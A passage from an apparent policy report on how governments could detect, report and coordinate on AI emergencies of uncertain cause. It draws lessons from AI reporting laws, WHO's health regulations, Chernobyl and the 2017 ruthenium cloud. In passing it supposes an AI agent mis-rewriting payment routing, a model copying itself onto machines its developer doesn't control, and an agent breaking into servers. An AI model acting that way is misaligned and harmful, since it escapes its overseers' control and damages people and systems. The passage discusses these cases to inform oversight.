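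If the payments failure happened on a Friday in December 2026, none of these rules would clearly require anyone to report that an AI agent might be involved. Article 73 would probably not apply yet. The general-purpose duty would fall on the developer of the underlying model, which might not know its model was inside the agent. An outage that engineers could fix over the weekend would also not count as an irreversible disruption. In California, the outage would count as a critical safety incident only if it led to deaths or injuries through a loss of control, or met the far stricter test for a catastrophic risk. Bad routing decisions alone would not be enough. The company might still have to report the outage under financial or cybersecurity rules.

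Bringing Article 73 fully into force would only partly help. The European Commission's text says that where some high-risk providers have equivalent reporting obligations under other EU laws, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. If the payments company's obligations under financial rules counted as equivalent, regulators would learn about the outage, but not necessarily about the agent.

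The laws also depend on a company recognising that its model was involved in an event that other people can see better. The payments engineers would notice the outage within minutes, but SB 53 puts the duty to report on the company that trained the model, and it doesn't require customers to tell that company what went wrong. Confidentiality clauses, which The Future Society's experts complained about, can make this worse. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a payments engineer could presumably report one. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

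The laws also don't set up a system for countries to alert each other. They mainly impose duties on companies, and the authorities that receive the reports have few obligations to pass them on. The EU goes furthest, because national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, even if they have taken no action on it. A provider must also report to the authorities of each member state where the incident occurred. If one of the three countries in the payments case were outside the EU, Article 73 would not require anyone to notify it.

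California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include a foreign regulator, but it doesn't have to. Otherwise, a foreign government might learn of an incident from the anonymised annual summaries that both states plan to produce, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Those summaries would come too late to help it respond to an outage in progress.

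New York has one provision that emergency planners could use. Each large frontier developer must file contact details for three people who will answer questions from the state's office "or other governmental entities". The law doesn't require them to be available at night or at weekends, but an official who suspected a particular developer's model would at least know whom to call. The law also lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including plans for sharing information after an incident, so the office could improve on this provision without a new statute.

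### China's emergency planning

China's February 2025 national emergency plan includes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" in the areas it lists. According to Zhang and colleagues, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session two months later that China should establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

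The September 2025 guide for generative AI services, from the standards committee TC260, is more detailed. It sorts security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, into ten categories and four severity levels. It follows the four phases that China uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under the guide, providers should continuously monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when they find a problem, and review their response afterwards.

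The guide recommends much more than filing a report, but it is not legally binding. Zhang and colleagues also think that China's current AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want regulators to require developers to decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. That would make an emergency less likely, but it would not help officials decide how to respond to an outage of unknown cause.

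Chinese regulators have acted on an AI risk well short of a catastrophe. In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security, and the country's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or core production data. The regulators could act without a report from the agent's developer, partly because the state controlled many of the organisations using it. The restrictions protected those organisations, but a company abroad running the same agent would still have needed a warning from its own government.

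## How the World Health Organization declares emergencies before the facts are in

Doctors often see people dying before they know why, so international health law can't make reporting depend on a known cause the way most AI reporting laws do. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, set out when a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak and how WHO can declare an international emergency. A government may have to notify WHO before anyone has identified the illness.

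### From three diseases to any unexplained illness

The 1969 version of the Regulations covered six diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, yellow fever and plague were left, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) by PAHO, the health agency for the Americas. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from China in 2003, the Regulations did not cover it because it was a new disease. Governments rewrote the rules two years later.

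The current International Health Regulations, as printed in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), define a disease as an illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that does or could significantly harm people. A government therefore has the same duty to notify WHO whether an outbreak began in a market, in a laboratory or with a deliberate poisoning, and it doesn't have to find out which first.

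### Two yeses out of four

Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a flowchart for deciding what to report. Four diseases skip most of it: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A government must report even a single case of any of these. Vaccination eradicated smallpox decades ago, for example, so one case means that something has gone badly wrong.

Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and some other diseases can spread quickly but sometimes stay local. For these, and for any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause, officials must answer four questions:

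1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. Eleven smaller questions help officials decide on those answers, and it is easy to answer yes to some of them. For example, the answer on the risk of travel or trade restrictions is yes if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information.

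An unknown cause makes a report more likely, because the annex lists an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event, and that can provide one of the two yes answers required for a report. Under the AI laws, by contrast, a company that doesn't know the cause often has a reason to wait.

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the Mongbwalu area of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). The annex gives cases among health staff as an example of serious impact, and nobody knew the cause of the illness. On a plain reading, these two facts were enough for notification, ten days before a laboratory confirmed a form of Ebola.

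### When officials can't answer the questions

Countries must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Once a government determines that an event is notifiable, it has 24 hours to tell WHO through its national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. Because the 24 hours start only after the assessment, a government could gain time by assessing slowly, much as a Californian developer could by being slow to discover an incident. The 48-hour standard limits this delay, at least in principle.

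Under Article 8, a government that has too little information to complete the flowchart should keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. Before the 2024 amendments the wording was "may", so the advice is now stronger, though still not quite a duty. In practice, the article lets a health official telephone WHO without first claiming that anything is an emergency.

WHO also makes it less risky for governments to report early. It generally doesn't share their reports with other countries until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread, or has evidence that control measures will probably fail or that the reporting country lacks the capacity to carry them out. It can also share reports when urgent measures are needed at borders. Neighbouring countries may therefore hear later than they would like.

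If a government says nothing, WHO can use other sources, such as doctors or news reports. Before acting on them, it must ask that government to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it has. Governments should also report evidence of a risk abroad, such as the arrival of a sick traveller, within 24 hours where practicable.

WHO used this route at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received details of the outbreak on 3 January. The reply took longer than the Regulations allow, but WHO did not need a formal notification before it could ask. If a government refuses an offer of help in assessing an event and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows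 with other countries.

### Who declares the emergency

WHO formally calls an emergency a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and could "potentially" require a coordinated international response. The word "potentially" lets WHO act before anyone is certain that countries need to respond together.

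The Director-General of WHO decides whether to declare an emergency, but must first consult the country where the event is happening. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks an emergency committee of outside experts for advice, which is not binding. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the 15 committee members who gave a view were against it.

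Other bodies can declare emergencies for their own regions. In 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared a continental mpox emergency before WHO declared a global one, as Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* (2026) recounts.

After a declaration, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO extends them. A country may take stricter measures, but WHO's rules require it to base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, or on whatever information exists if the evidence is insufficient. The measures must not restrict travel and trade more than reasonable alternatives would. If the country turns travellers away or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must generally explain why to WHO.

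So the Regulations require much more of a government that closes its border than of one that only reports a possible emergency. The response to the payments failure needed the same separation between notifying, declaring and coercing.

### The declarations of 2009, 2014 and 2020

WHO has sometimes declared an emergency after a handful of confirmed cases and sometimes waited for more than a thousand.

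| Outbreak | Notice or alert reaches WHO | WHO declares an emergency | Days between | Confirmed cases when WHO declares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | About 25 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | About 1,070 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 10 |

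The 2009 influenza alarm began with two children in California. They had a new subtype of the virus, so the United States had to notify WHO whether or not they were very ill. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency a week later, when Mexico was reporting dozens of deaths from pneumonia.

Most of the later criticism concerned Chan's declaration of a pandemic on 11 June. She made it under a separate scale of phases, which measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Several European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses, but fewer than one in ten of its people were vaccinated. WHO eventually counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, far fewer than many people had feared. In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted public money and unjustified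 fear.

In 2011, a review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated that the virus had killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. Laboratory tests had confirmed only a minority of those deaths.

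WHO was right in 2009 that a new virus was spreading around the world, so it is too simple to call its declaration a false alarm. The expensive mistake was letting a judgement about spread trigger purchases that made sense only for a severe disease. Governments could repeat that mistake with AI if a declaration automatically shut down services that hospitals depend on.

In 2014, by contrast, WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola even though the cause was known. Guinea reported its outbreak in March, after a laboratory had identified the virus. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when countries had reported 1,711 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and 932 deaths. More than 11,000 people died before the epidemic ended.

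Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries, harming their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It also found nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, which helps explain why officials hesitated. The panel wanted an intermediate level of alarm so that WHO could call for help earlier without declaring a full emergency.

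There was still no intermediate level in January 2020. Chinese scientists had identified and sequenced the new coronavirus within two weeks of the first alert, but nobody knew how easily it spread or how often it killed. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split roughly in half. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given that the only choices were yes and no. Tedros did not declare one until 30 January, when the committee met again and agreed that there was an emergency. China's confirmed cases had risen from 557 to 7,711 in the week between the meetings.

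An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come at the first meeting, a week earlier. But an earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and the panel was at least as critical of how they responded. Many waited through February to see what would happen and took strong action only after WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

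### The new tier sits above the old one

In 2024 WHO's member states amended the Regulations, adding a higher category, the "pandemic emergency". The changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. To qualify, an event must already be an ordinary international emergency and be caused by a communicable disease. It must also meet four further conditions: wide spread within and between several states, more cases than their health systems can handle, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before the spread, strain or disruption happens.

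The new tier partly addresses the complaint that the alarm was all-or-nothing. WHO can now declare an emergency over a regional outbreak and say in the same statement that it isn't a pandemic emergency. If officials no longer worry that a declaration will sound like a warning of another COVID-19, they may declare emergencies sooner.

But Stocking's panel had wanted a level below the emergency, for events that were worrying and still unclear, and governments instead added one above it. The steps available in the first days of an unexplained illness are therefore much the same as before. Countries can consult the WHO, notify it, and then wait for a declaration. The higher tier is mainly a stronger signal. It adds few powers of its own, because most of the amended provisions apply to both kinds of emergency.

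The wording would still help anyone repairing the capacity requirement in Truby's definition, because it covers only the health systems of the affected states and can be met by a high risk that they will fail to cope.

### Ebola in May 2026

The present system had its first real test twelve days after the alert from Mongbwalu. A rapid response team investigated on 13 May, and on 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus. Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

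WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from Congo had tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, with no apparent link between them. WHO was significantly uncertain about how many people had the virus and where. It took some of the evidence as a sign that the outbreak was much larger than the count, particularly because eight of the first 13 samples were positive. No vaccine or treatment for this virus had been approved. WHO declared an emergency before it knew how large the outbreak was because the evidence it had was already alarming.

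In 2020 Tedros had waited a week for a divided committee. This time he consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, then declared the emergency before convening the committee. According to WHO (2026), no Director-General had declared an emergency in that order before. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, including that this was not a pandemic emergency.

The first version of the statement wrongly listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa. A further test came back negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The declaration could stand because it did not depend on that case. An AI declaration issued within hours would probably need corrections too, and it could stand more easily after them if it were based on the whole pattern of harm instead of a single claim about one system.

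WHO also varied its advice with the risk. *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rates the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the region, and low for all other countries. WHO advised Congo and Uganda to isolate patients and screen departing travellers, and advised distant countries only to prepare for a possible case. Uganda, with two confirmed cases, postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people.

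WHO told other countries not to close their borders, a step it said governments usually take out of fear. Within days, the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although WHO had listed no cases in South Sudan, as Völkerrechtsblog reports. Canada suspended for 90 days the immigration documents of residents of the same countries. Such bans can make the next government slower to report an outbreak. A country that reported a suspected AI failure might expect similar treatment, such as neighbours disconnecting their networks from its data centres.

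WHO declared the emergency quickly by its own standards, but the outbreak had begun long before. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports a CDC estimate that the first infection occurred around 1 April, and the Red Cross thought that three of its workers had caught the virus in late March. The Regulations can set deadlines for assessing an illness once somebody has noticed it, but they can't ensure that clinics detect it. Völkerrechtsblog blames part of the delay on American aid cuts, which ended the jobs of thousands of community health workers who used to spot outbreaks.

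The declaration also did not stop the epidemic in Congo. By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which names growing insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Uganda, which had very different means of responding, did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) notes that when the committee met again in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July.

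### What would carry over to AI

Officials could assess the payments failure using something like Annex 2 at eleven on Friday morning. The impact is serious because shops and pharmacies in three countries can't take cards, and the failure has already crossed borders. Officials could therefore answer yes to two of the questions without having to say anything about the agent.

WHO's practice of ignoring the source would be hard to copy for AI, though. Disease is an effect, so WHO can tell that a fever falls within its remit without knowing where it came from. AI is a possible cause, so a body for AI emergencies that ignored causes would be overwhelmed by ordinary outages. Truby's suspicion clause carries the same risk. An "AI emergency" is more like an outbreak from a laboratory than like disease in general, because both are defined partly by their source.

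Under the Regulations, if a notification involves the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency or another international organisation, WHO must immediately pass it on to that organisation. Similarly, a centre for digital emergencies of all kinds could take the first call about the payments failure and bring in AI specialists once someone suspected the agent. This would probably work better than asking an AI body to decide during the first call whether the event was its responsibility.

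An always-notify list could cover the few AI events that would be alarming even as isolated cases. One candidate is a model copying itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. Listing it would mean governments heard about it before anyone was hurt. The list would have to stay short, and it would help only with events that people could recognise. Before 2005, the international health rules were little more than a list of diseases, which did not include SARS.

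Article 8 may be the easiest part to borrow. It would create a standing rule for the telephone call that commits nobody to a declaration, and would make the call confidential.

### Blood samples and server logs

Health officials can usually count on learning the cause of an outbreak fairly soon, though the first answer may be wrong. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes WHO officials as saying that the Bundibugyo virus had circulated for "a couple months" before laboratories identified it, partly because the early tests were for a different Ebola strain and came back negative. The symptoms also resembled malaria. But once investigators suspected another strain, they could run a different test on patients' blood, another laboratory could repeat it, and each new patient provided another sample.

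Evidence tends to accumulate during an epidemic, but it can disappear after a software failure. The evidence about the payments agent would be in logs that the company controls and might overwrite. No outside laboratory can take a fresh sample of what the agent did at 9.52 on Friday morning. Engineers could run the agent again, but that would show what it might do, and the result could differ between runs.

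An AI version of the Regulations would therefore need a duty to save logs from the first call and rules for access to them. The health rules require countries to help move specimens across borders for testing, subject to national law. The AI equivalent would let investigators in one country see records held by a company in another. Companies would resist this far more than hospitals resist sending blood samples. A government can send its own doctors into a hospital, but if another country asked it about the agent, it would have to ask the payments company, which might have to ask the model's developer.

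The deadlines would have to be much shorter for AI emergencies, since the payments failure reached two neighbouring countries within an hour. If a government had 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it, an international body might not hear about a failure that began at ten on Friday until Monday morning. If the government then disputed that it was an emergency, 48 hours of consultation would last until Wednesday.

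Governments would also need to be able to end an AI emergency even if they never learn its cause. The health rules already allow this, because an emergency ends when the event no longer meets the definition. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, while scientists were still arguing about where the virus had come from.

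## Chernobyl, the 2017 ruthenium cloud and nuclear early notification

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn the countries downwind, which found out from their own instruments. Governments wrote such a treaty within five months. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium crossed Europe, and no government has admitted that the cloud came from its territory. In both cases, other countries had to decide what to do before anyone told them where the radiation was coming from.

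### Three days in April 1986

The reactor exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday 26 April. Officials in Moscow knew within hours that there had been a serious accident. On Sunday afternoon, buses evacuated the nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town beside the plant. Soviet authorities still had not told the Soviet public or other governments about the accident.

At about seven on Monday morning, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant. The staff assumed that their own plant was leaking and evacuated hundreds of people while they looked for the fault. They didn't find one, and other monitoring stations were also detecting radiation, so the source had to be somewhere else. The mixture of radioactive elements in the air pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about an accident,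 Soviet officials said they knew of none.

At nine that evening, Soviet television announced in a few sentences that there had been an accident at Chernobyl, one reactor was damaged, and the government had set up a commission. The statement included no radiation levels and no advice for anyone abroad.

In about twelve hours, Sweden had worked out what kind of accident it was and roughly where it had happened, without any help from the Soviet Union. This was enough for Sweden to rule out its own reactors, take more samples and ask the Soviet government about the accident. But Swedish scientists couldn't tell how much more radiation was coming, because that depended on the state of a reactor they couldn't see.

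Polish stations had also detected the cloud on Monday. On Tuesday evening, knowing little more than the name of the plant, Poland began giving people iodine, which stops the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. It handed out more than 17 million doses, mostly to children. Iodine works best before exposure or within hours of it, but the Soviet Union did not give a full account of the accident until a meeting in Vienna in late August. The treatment was cheap and mostly safe, so Poland would have lost little if the cloud had been thinner than it feared.

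### What the Convention requires

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

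Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as printed by the Centre for International Law, requires a state to report an accident that meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control. It must be one from which a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur". And it must have caused, or be capable of causing, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

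The second condition is that the duty to notify can begin before any harm occurs. If a reactor loses its cooling but no radioactive material has escaped, its government may already have to notify neighbouring countries. A similar rule for AI might have covered the payments failure before any card stopped working, if the engineers had noticed at nine o'clock that the agent was rewriting routing tables for three countries.

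The third condition excludes minor leaks, but the Convention sets no numerical threshold for it. The state where the accident happens has to judge whether the release could matter to another state, and it often has the most to lose by deciding that it could. Specialists can at least argue about radiation using agreed units and dose limits, but no comparable unit exists for the danger from a malfunctioning AI agent.

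The list of facilities includes every reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste plants, transport, and radioactive materials in medicine, industry and spacecraft. It leaves out nuclear weapons, though the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain accidents involving them. Article 3 lets states report other nuclear accidents.

The list identifies which accidents count, so nobody has to establish why a reactor failed before reporting it. Sommario observes in *The International Legal Framework for Disaster Response and Recovery Activities* that the Convention avoids defining a disaster and treats a nuclear accident as one in itself. The list works because people generally know whether a building contains a reactor. A list of AI facilities could name the data centres where companies train the largest models, but the payments agent was running inside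 an ordinary financial company. A list broad enough to include that company would also include a large part of the economy.

A government that has to report must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. The IAEA passes the message on at once. The government must then promptly send what it knows about the release, the weather, its monitoring results and any protective measures. It must also give the "assumed or established cause", which means it can send its best guess and correct it later. Each country must keep a contact point available at all hours.

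The notification system depends on the state of origin. The Convention does not require a country that detects radiation from elsewhere to report it, nor does it give the IAEA power to inspect the suspected source. Article 6 requires prompt answers to follow-up questions, but its wording applies to a state that is already providing information, so a state that denies having had an accident could argue that the duty does not apply to it. WHO is in a better position because it can question a government without waiting for a notification. States can take disputes over the Convention to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though some have opted out, and they must first consult for up to a year.

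### Ruthenium over Europe

In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106 in their air filters. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear reactors, and hospitals use it to treat eye tumours, but the air doesn't normally contain any. IRSN (2018), the French radiation safety institute, counted detections in 31 countries. The highest reading reported to the IAEA came from Bucharest on 30 September, at 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a millibecquerel is a thousandth of that.)

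These amounts were harmless. IRSN calculated that an adult who breathed air containing 1,000 millibecquerels per cubic metre for a year would receive half the recommended annual dose limit for the public. By the same arithmetic, a year at the Bucharest peak would give about 7% of the limit, but the cloud passed in days.

The readings needed interpreting because many stations changed their filters only once a week, which diluted a short cloud with days of clean air. IRSN gives the example of a one-day cloud that would register as 42 millibecquerels on a daily filter and 5.9 on a weekly one. Several dozen sites in Romania took readings several times a day, and Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* describes how researchers used them to follow the cloud westward across the country between 29 September and 3 October.

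### How modelling narrowed the origin

A reactor accident would have released many radioactive elements, but the filters held almost nothing unusual except ruthenium. That left plants that reprocess used nuclear fuel, makers of radioactive sources, and perhaps a satellite burning up in the atmosphere. The IAEA found that no satellite carrying ruthenium-106 had come down in that period.

Locating the source took a few days longer. On 5 October a German official could say only that the release might have happened in eastern Europe, according to Associated Press' *Spike in airborne radioactivity detected in Europe* (2017). *About that radioactive plume of Ru-106* (2017), by Safecast, a group that tracks radiation data, reports that Germany's radiation protection office named the southern Urals as the likely origin on 8 October and that IRSN reached a similar conclusion the next day.

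For its fuller analysis, IRSN laid a grid over Europe and western Asia and treated each of its 720 points as a possible source. For each point, it used weather data to work out which daily releases would best explain 368 measurements from 161 stations. In mathematical terms, it looked for the releases σ that minimised

J(σ) = ‖μ − Hσ‖² + λ²‖σ‖²

Here μ is the set of measurements, and H is the model's prediction of how much each station would pick up from a standard release at that point. The first term grows as the predictions move away from the measurements. The second penalises very large releases, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Stations that found no ruthenium also helped, because they ruled out sources whose cloud would have passed over them.

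IRSN then checked how many predictions came within a factor of two of the measurements. For assumed release points between the Volga and the Urals, more than 40% did. The share dropped to about 30% at the border between Russia and Ukraine, and below 20% towards western Europe and Siberia. These percentages matter as a comparison between locations, and western Europe was clearly a bad fit, but the model could not identify a particular building. The likely release was between 100 and 300 trillion becquerels, according to IRSN's *Detection of ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2017).

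### Russia's denial

The suspected area contains Mayak, a large reprocessing complex belonging to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Rosatom said there had been no incident at any of its sites. Kazakhstan, a possible source in some early analyses, also denied having had an accident.

Russia's own weather service made the denial harder to believe. Nuclear Engineering International reports that on 21 November the service drew attention to samples from two stations within 100 km of Mayak, with ruthenium readings 986 and 440 times the previous month's background. The service called this "extremely high contamination" but said that it was far below permissible limits and that the data didn't reveal the source.

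Rosatom had some reasonable arguments. The air reading in Bucharest was about twice the higher of those two readings, which is odd if the release happened near Mayak. Rosatom added, in a 2019 statement reported in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, that a release that large would have set off alarms at the plant, and that an independent laboratory found no excess exposure in the 250 employees it checked. But the fallout on the ground was evidence against Rosatom's position. IRSN's data include up to 343 becquerels per square metre at Metlino, near Mayak, compared with 78 in Kraków, and the earliest deposits were in the southern Urals, on 23 September.

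The strongest evidence came later, from *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared four air filters used at a station in Vienna before and after the cloud passed with one that was running there at the time. The proportions of stable ruthenium isotopes, which do not decay, matched used fuel from a Russian-designed type of civilian power reactor and did not match the production of weapons plutonium. Many countries have such reactors, so the match alone doesn't show that the release came from Russia. But few places reprocess the fuel, and Mayak routinely does. Together with the wind data, this makes Mayak by far the most likely source, though Russia still denies it.

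It is less clear that Russia broke the Convention, even if the release came from Mayak. The ruthenium was harmless by the time it reached other countries, so Russia could argue that it had no radiological significance for them. The best reply is that the Convention also covers releases that *could* be significant, and an operator who has just lost that much ruthenium can't be sure where the wind will take it. But the Convention leaves the first judgement of significance to the government that would be embarrassed by notifying others.

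### What other countries did without a confession

The IAEA asked for measurements so that it could recommend protective measures if needed, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. By 13 October, 36 countries had sent theirs. The IAEA also asked 43 countries in the region whether anything had happened that could explain the cloud, and Hopp and colleagues note that none reported an event. The IAEA told its members that the risk to health was very low and that it couldn't identify a location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". It circulated this message on a closed system, and the public saw it only because someone leaked it.

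In November Russia announced an international commission, which met twice in early 2018. Its members included Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, Finland and Norway, according to NucNet. *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, by the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG, says the commission reached no joint conclusion on the source. ENSREG had asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site, but did not get a positive answer.

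Still, other European countries could protect themselves without anyone admitting to the release. IRSN estimated that a similar accident in France would have required protective measures for people within a few kilometres, and that food could have exceeded legal limits for tens of kilometres. It therefore considered whether contaminated food, especially mushrooms, might reach France from the release area. It judged this extremely unlikely and saw no need for systematic controls, but suggested random checks as a precaution. This was a sensible response to a credible suspicion, and France could carry it out without accusing anyone.

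The people who might have needed more protection lived close to the source, and no foreign laboratory could tell them to stay indoors or throw away their vegetables.

The IAEA faced the same limit in June 2020, when a station in Sweden detected three radioactive isotopes. The agency asked its members for information, which IAEA (2020) calls standard practice. The mixture suggested that the isotopes came from a reactor, but World Nuclear News' *Source of low-level European release remains unknown* reports that the IAEA could not identify which one.

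### Neighbours can't sample an AI system from outside

Any country with an air filter and a laboratory could check for ruthenium without Russia's permission, and 31 countries could compare results. The filter in Vienna was still useful long after the cloud had gone.

The neighbours in the payments case would have no equivalent. Their banks could record which payments failed and when, and those records might show that the trouble began in the foreign data centre. But a card declined because of an AI agent looks much like one declined because of a bad update, and only the company's logs could show which had happened. Outsiders also had to take Rosatom's word for its alarm records and staff tests, but in 2017 they could weigh its account against hundreds of independent measurements. After an AI failure, outsiders may have little evidence beyond the company's account.

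If an AI agent breaks into another firm's servers, that firm may also have a record of the commands the agent used and where they came from. The record could reveal the attack without showing whether a person or a model chose each step. A neighbouring government would then depend on two companies for information, the developer and the victim, and either might have reasons to keep quiet.

Governments could improve this a little by getting banks, hospitals and network operators to agree on what they record during an outage, so that countries could compare observations. Article 8 of the Convention offers a modest precedent. It has the IAEA help countries without nuclear programmes look into setting up radiation monitoring if they border a country that has such a programme but hasn't joined the Convention. For AI, shared monitoring would help a country detect the effects and locate the company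 involved, but it would rarely reveal what a model had done.

An AI agreement should therefore let the affected state start the process, rather than rely on the state of origin as the Convention does. Some disaster treaties already allow this. Sommario cites one between Argentina and Chile under which any event "so described by the Party requiring assistance" counts as a disaster. The state where the AI system runs would then have to answer questions by a deadline, even if it denied that AI was involved. It might still lie, but staying silent would no longer comply with the agreement.

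### Does a treaty need a known culprit?

Chernobyl also supports taking attribution seriously, because governments seem more willing to make lasting commitments when they can clearly see where the harm came from. By the third day, governments knew that the radiation came from a Soviet reactor. Five months later, they had agreed on the notification treaty and a second one on emergency assistance. After COVID-19, by contrast, governments argued about the origin of the virus and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement.

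But in 1986 it helped governments just to know which plant the radiation came from, while experts still disagreed about why the reactor had exploded. The Soviet account that August mostly blamed the operators, and in 1992 an IAEA advisory group put much more weight on the reactor's design. The treaties also did not settle who should pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union never compensated the countries downwind. For an AI agreement, it might be enough to establish that a particular company's agent was involved, without settling whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or the way the company had installed it.

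Knowing the source was only one of several things that helped governments agree on a treaty after Chernobyl. The harm had visibly crossed borders, the IAEA already included both Cold War blocs, and it had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 also had a known source, but it did no real harm abroad and led to no comparable treaty. The ruthenium cloud led to no new treaty either, but it is weak evidence that attribution matters, because it was also harmless outside Russia. Governments eventually adopted the pandemic agreement in 2025 without settling where the COVID-19 virus had come from.

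Attribution probably makes a treaty easier to reach, but it isn't necessary, and it would be a poor condition for emergency action. Sweden searched its Forsmark nuclear plant before it knew the radiation came from abroad, and Poland handed out iodine months before it had a proper account of the accident. If they had waited for the evidence that treaty negotiators might want, they would have acted too late.

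## Large outages whose cause was unknown in the first hours

In April 1986, the Swedes could at least tell from their detectors that they were dealing with radiation. But when computers or a power grid fail in several countries at once, people may know only that things have stopped working, and an accident can look much like an attack. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 both began that way. These cases show what governments did before they knew the cause, and what a suspicion of AI might have added. They can't show whether an AI alert would catch a real AI failure, because investigators traced neither to AI.

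### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

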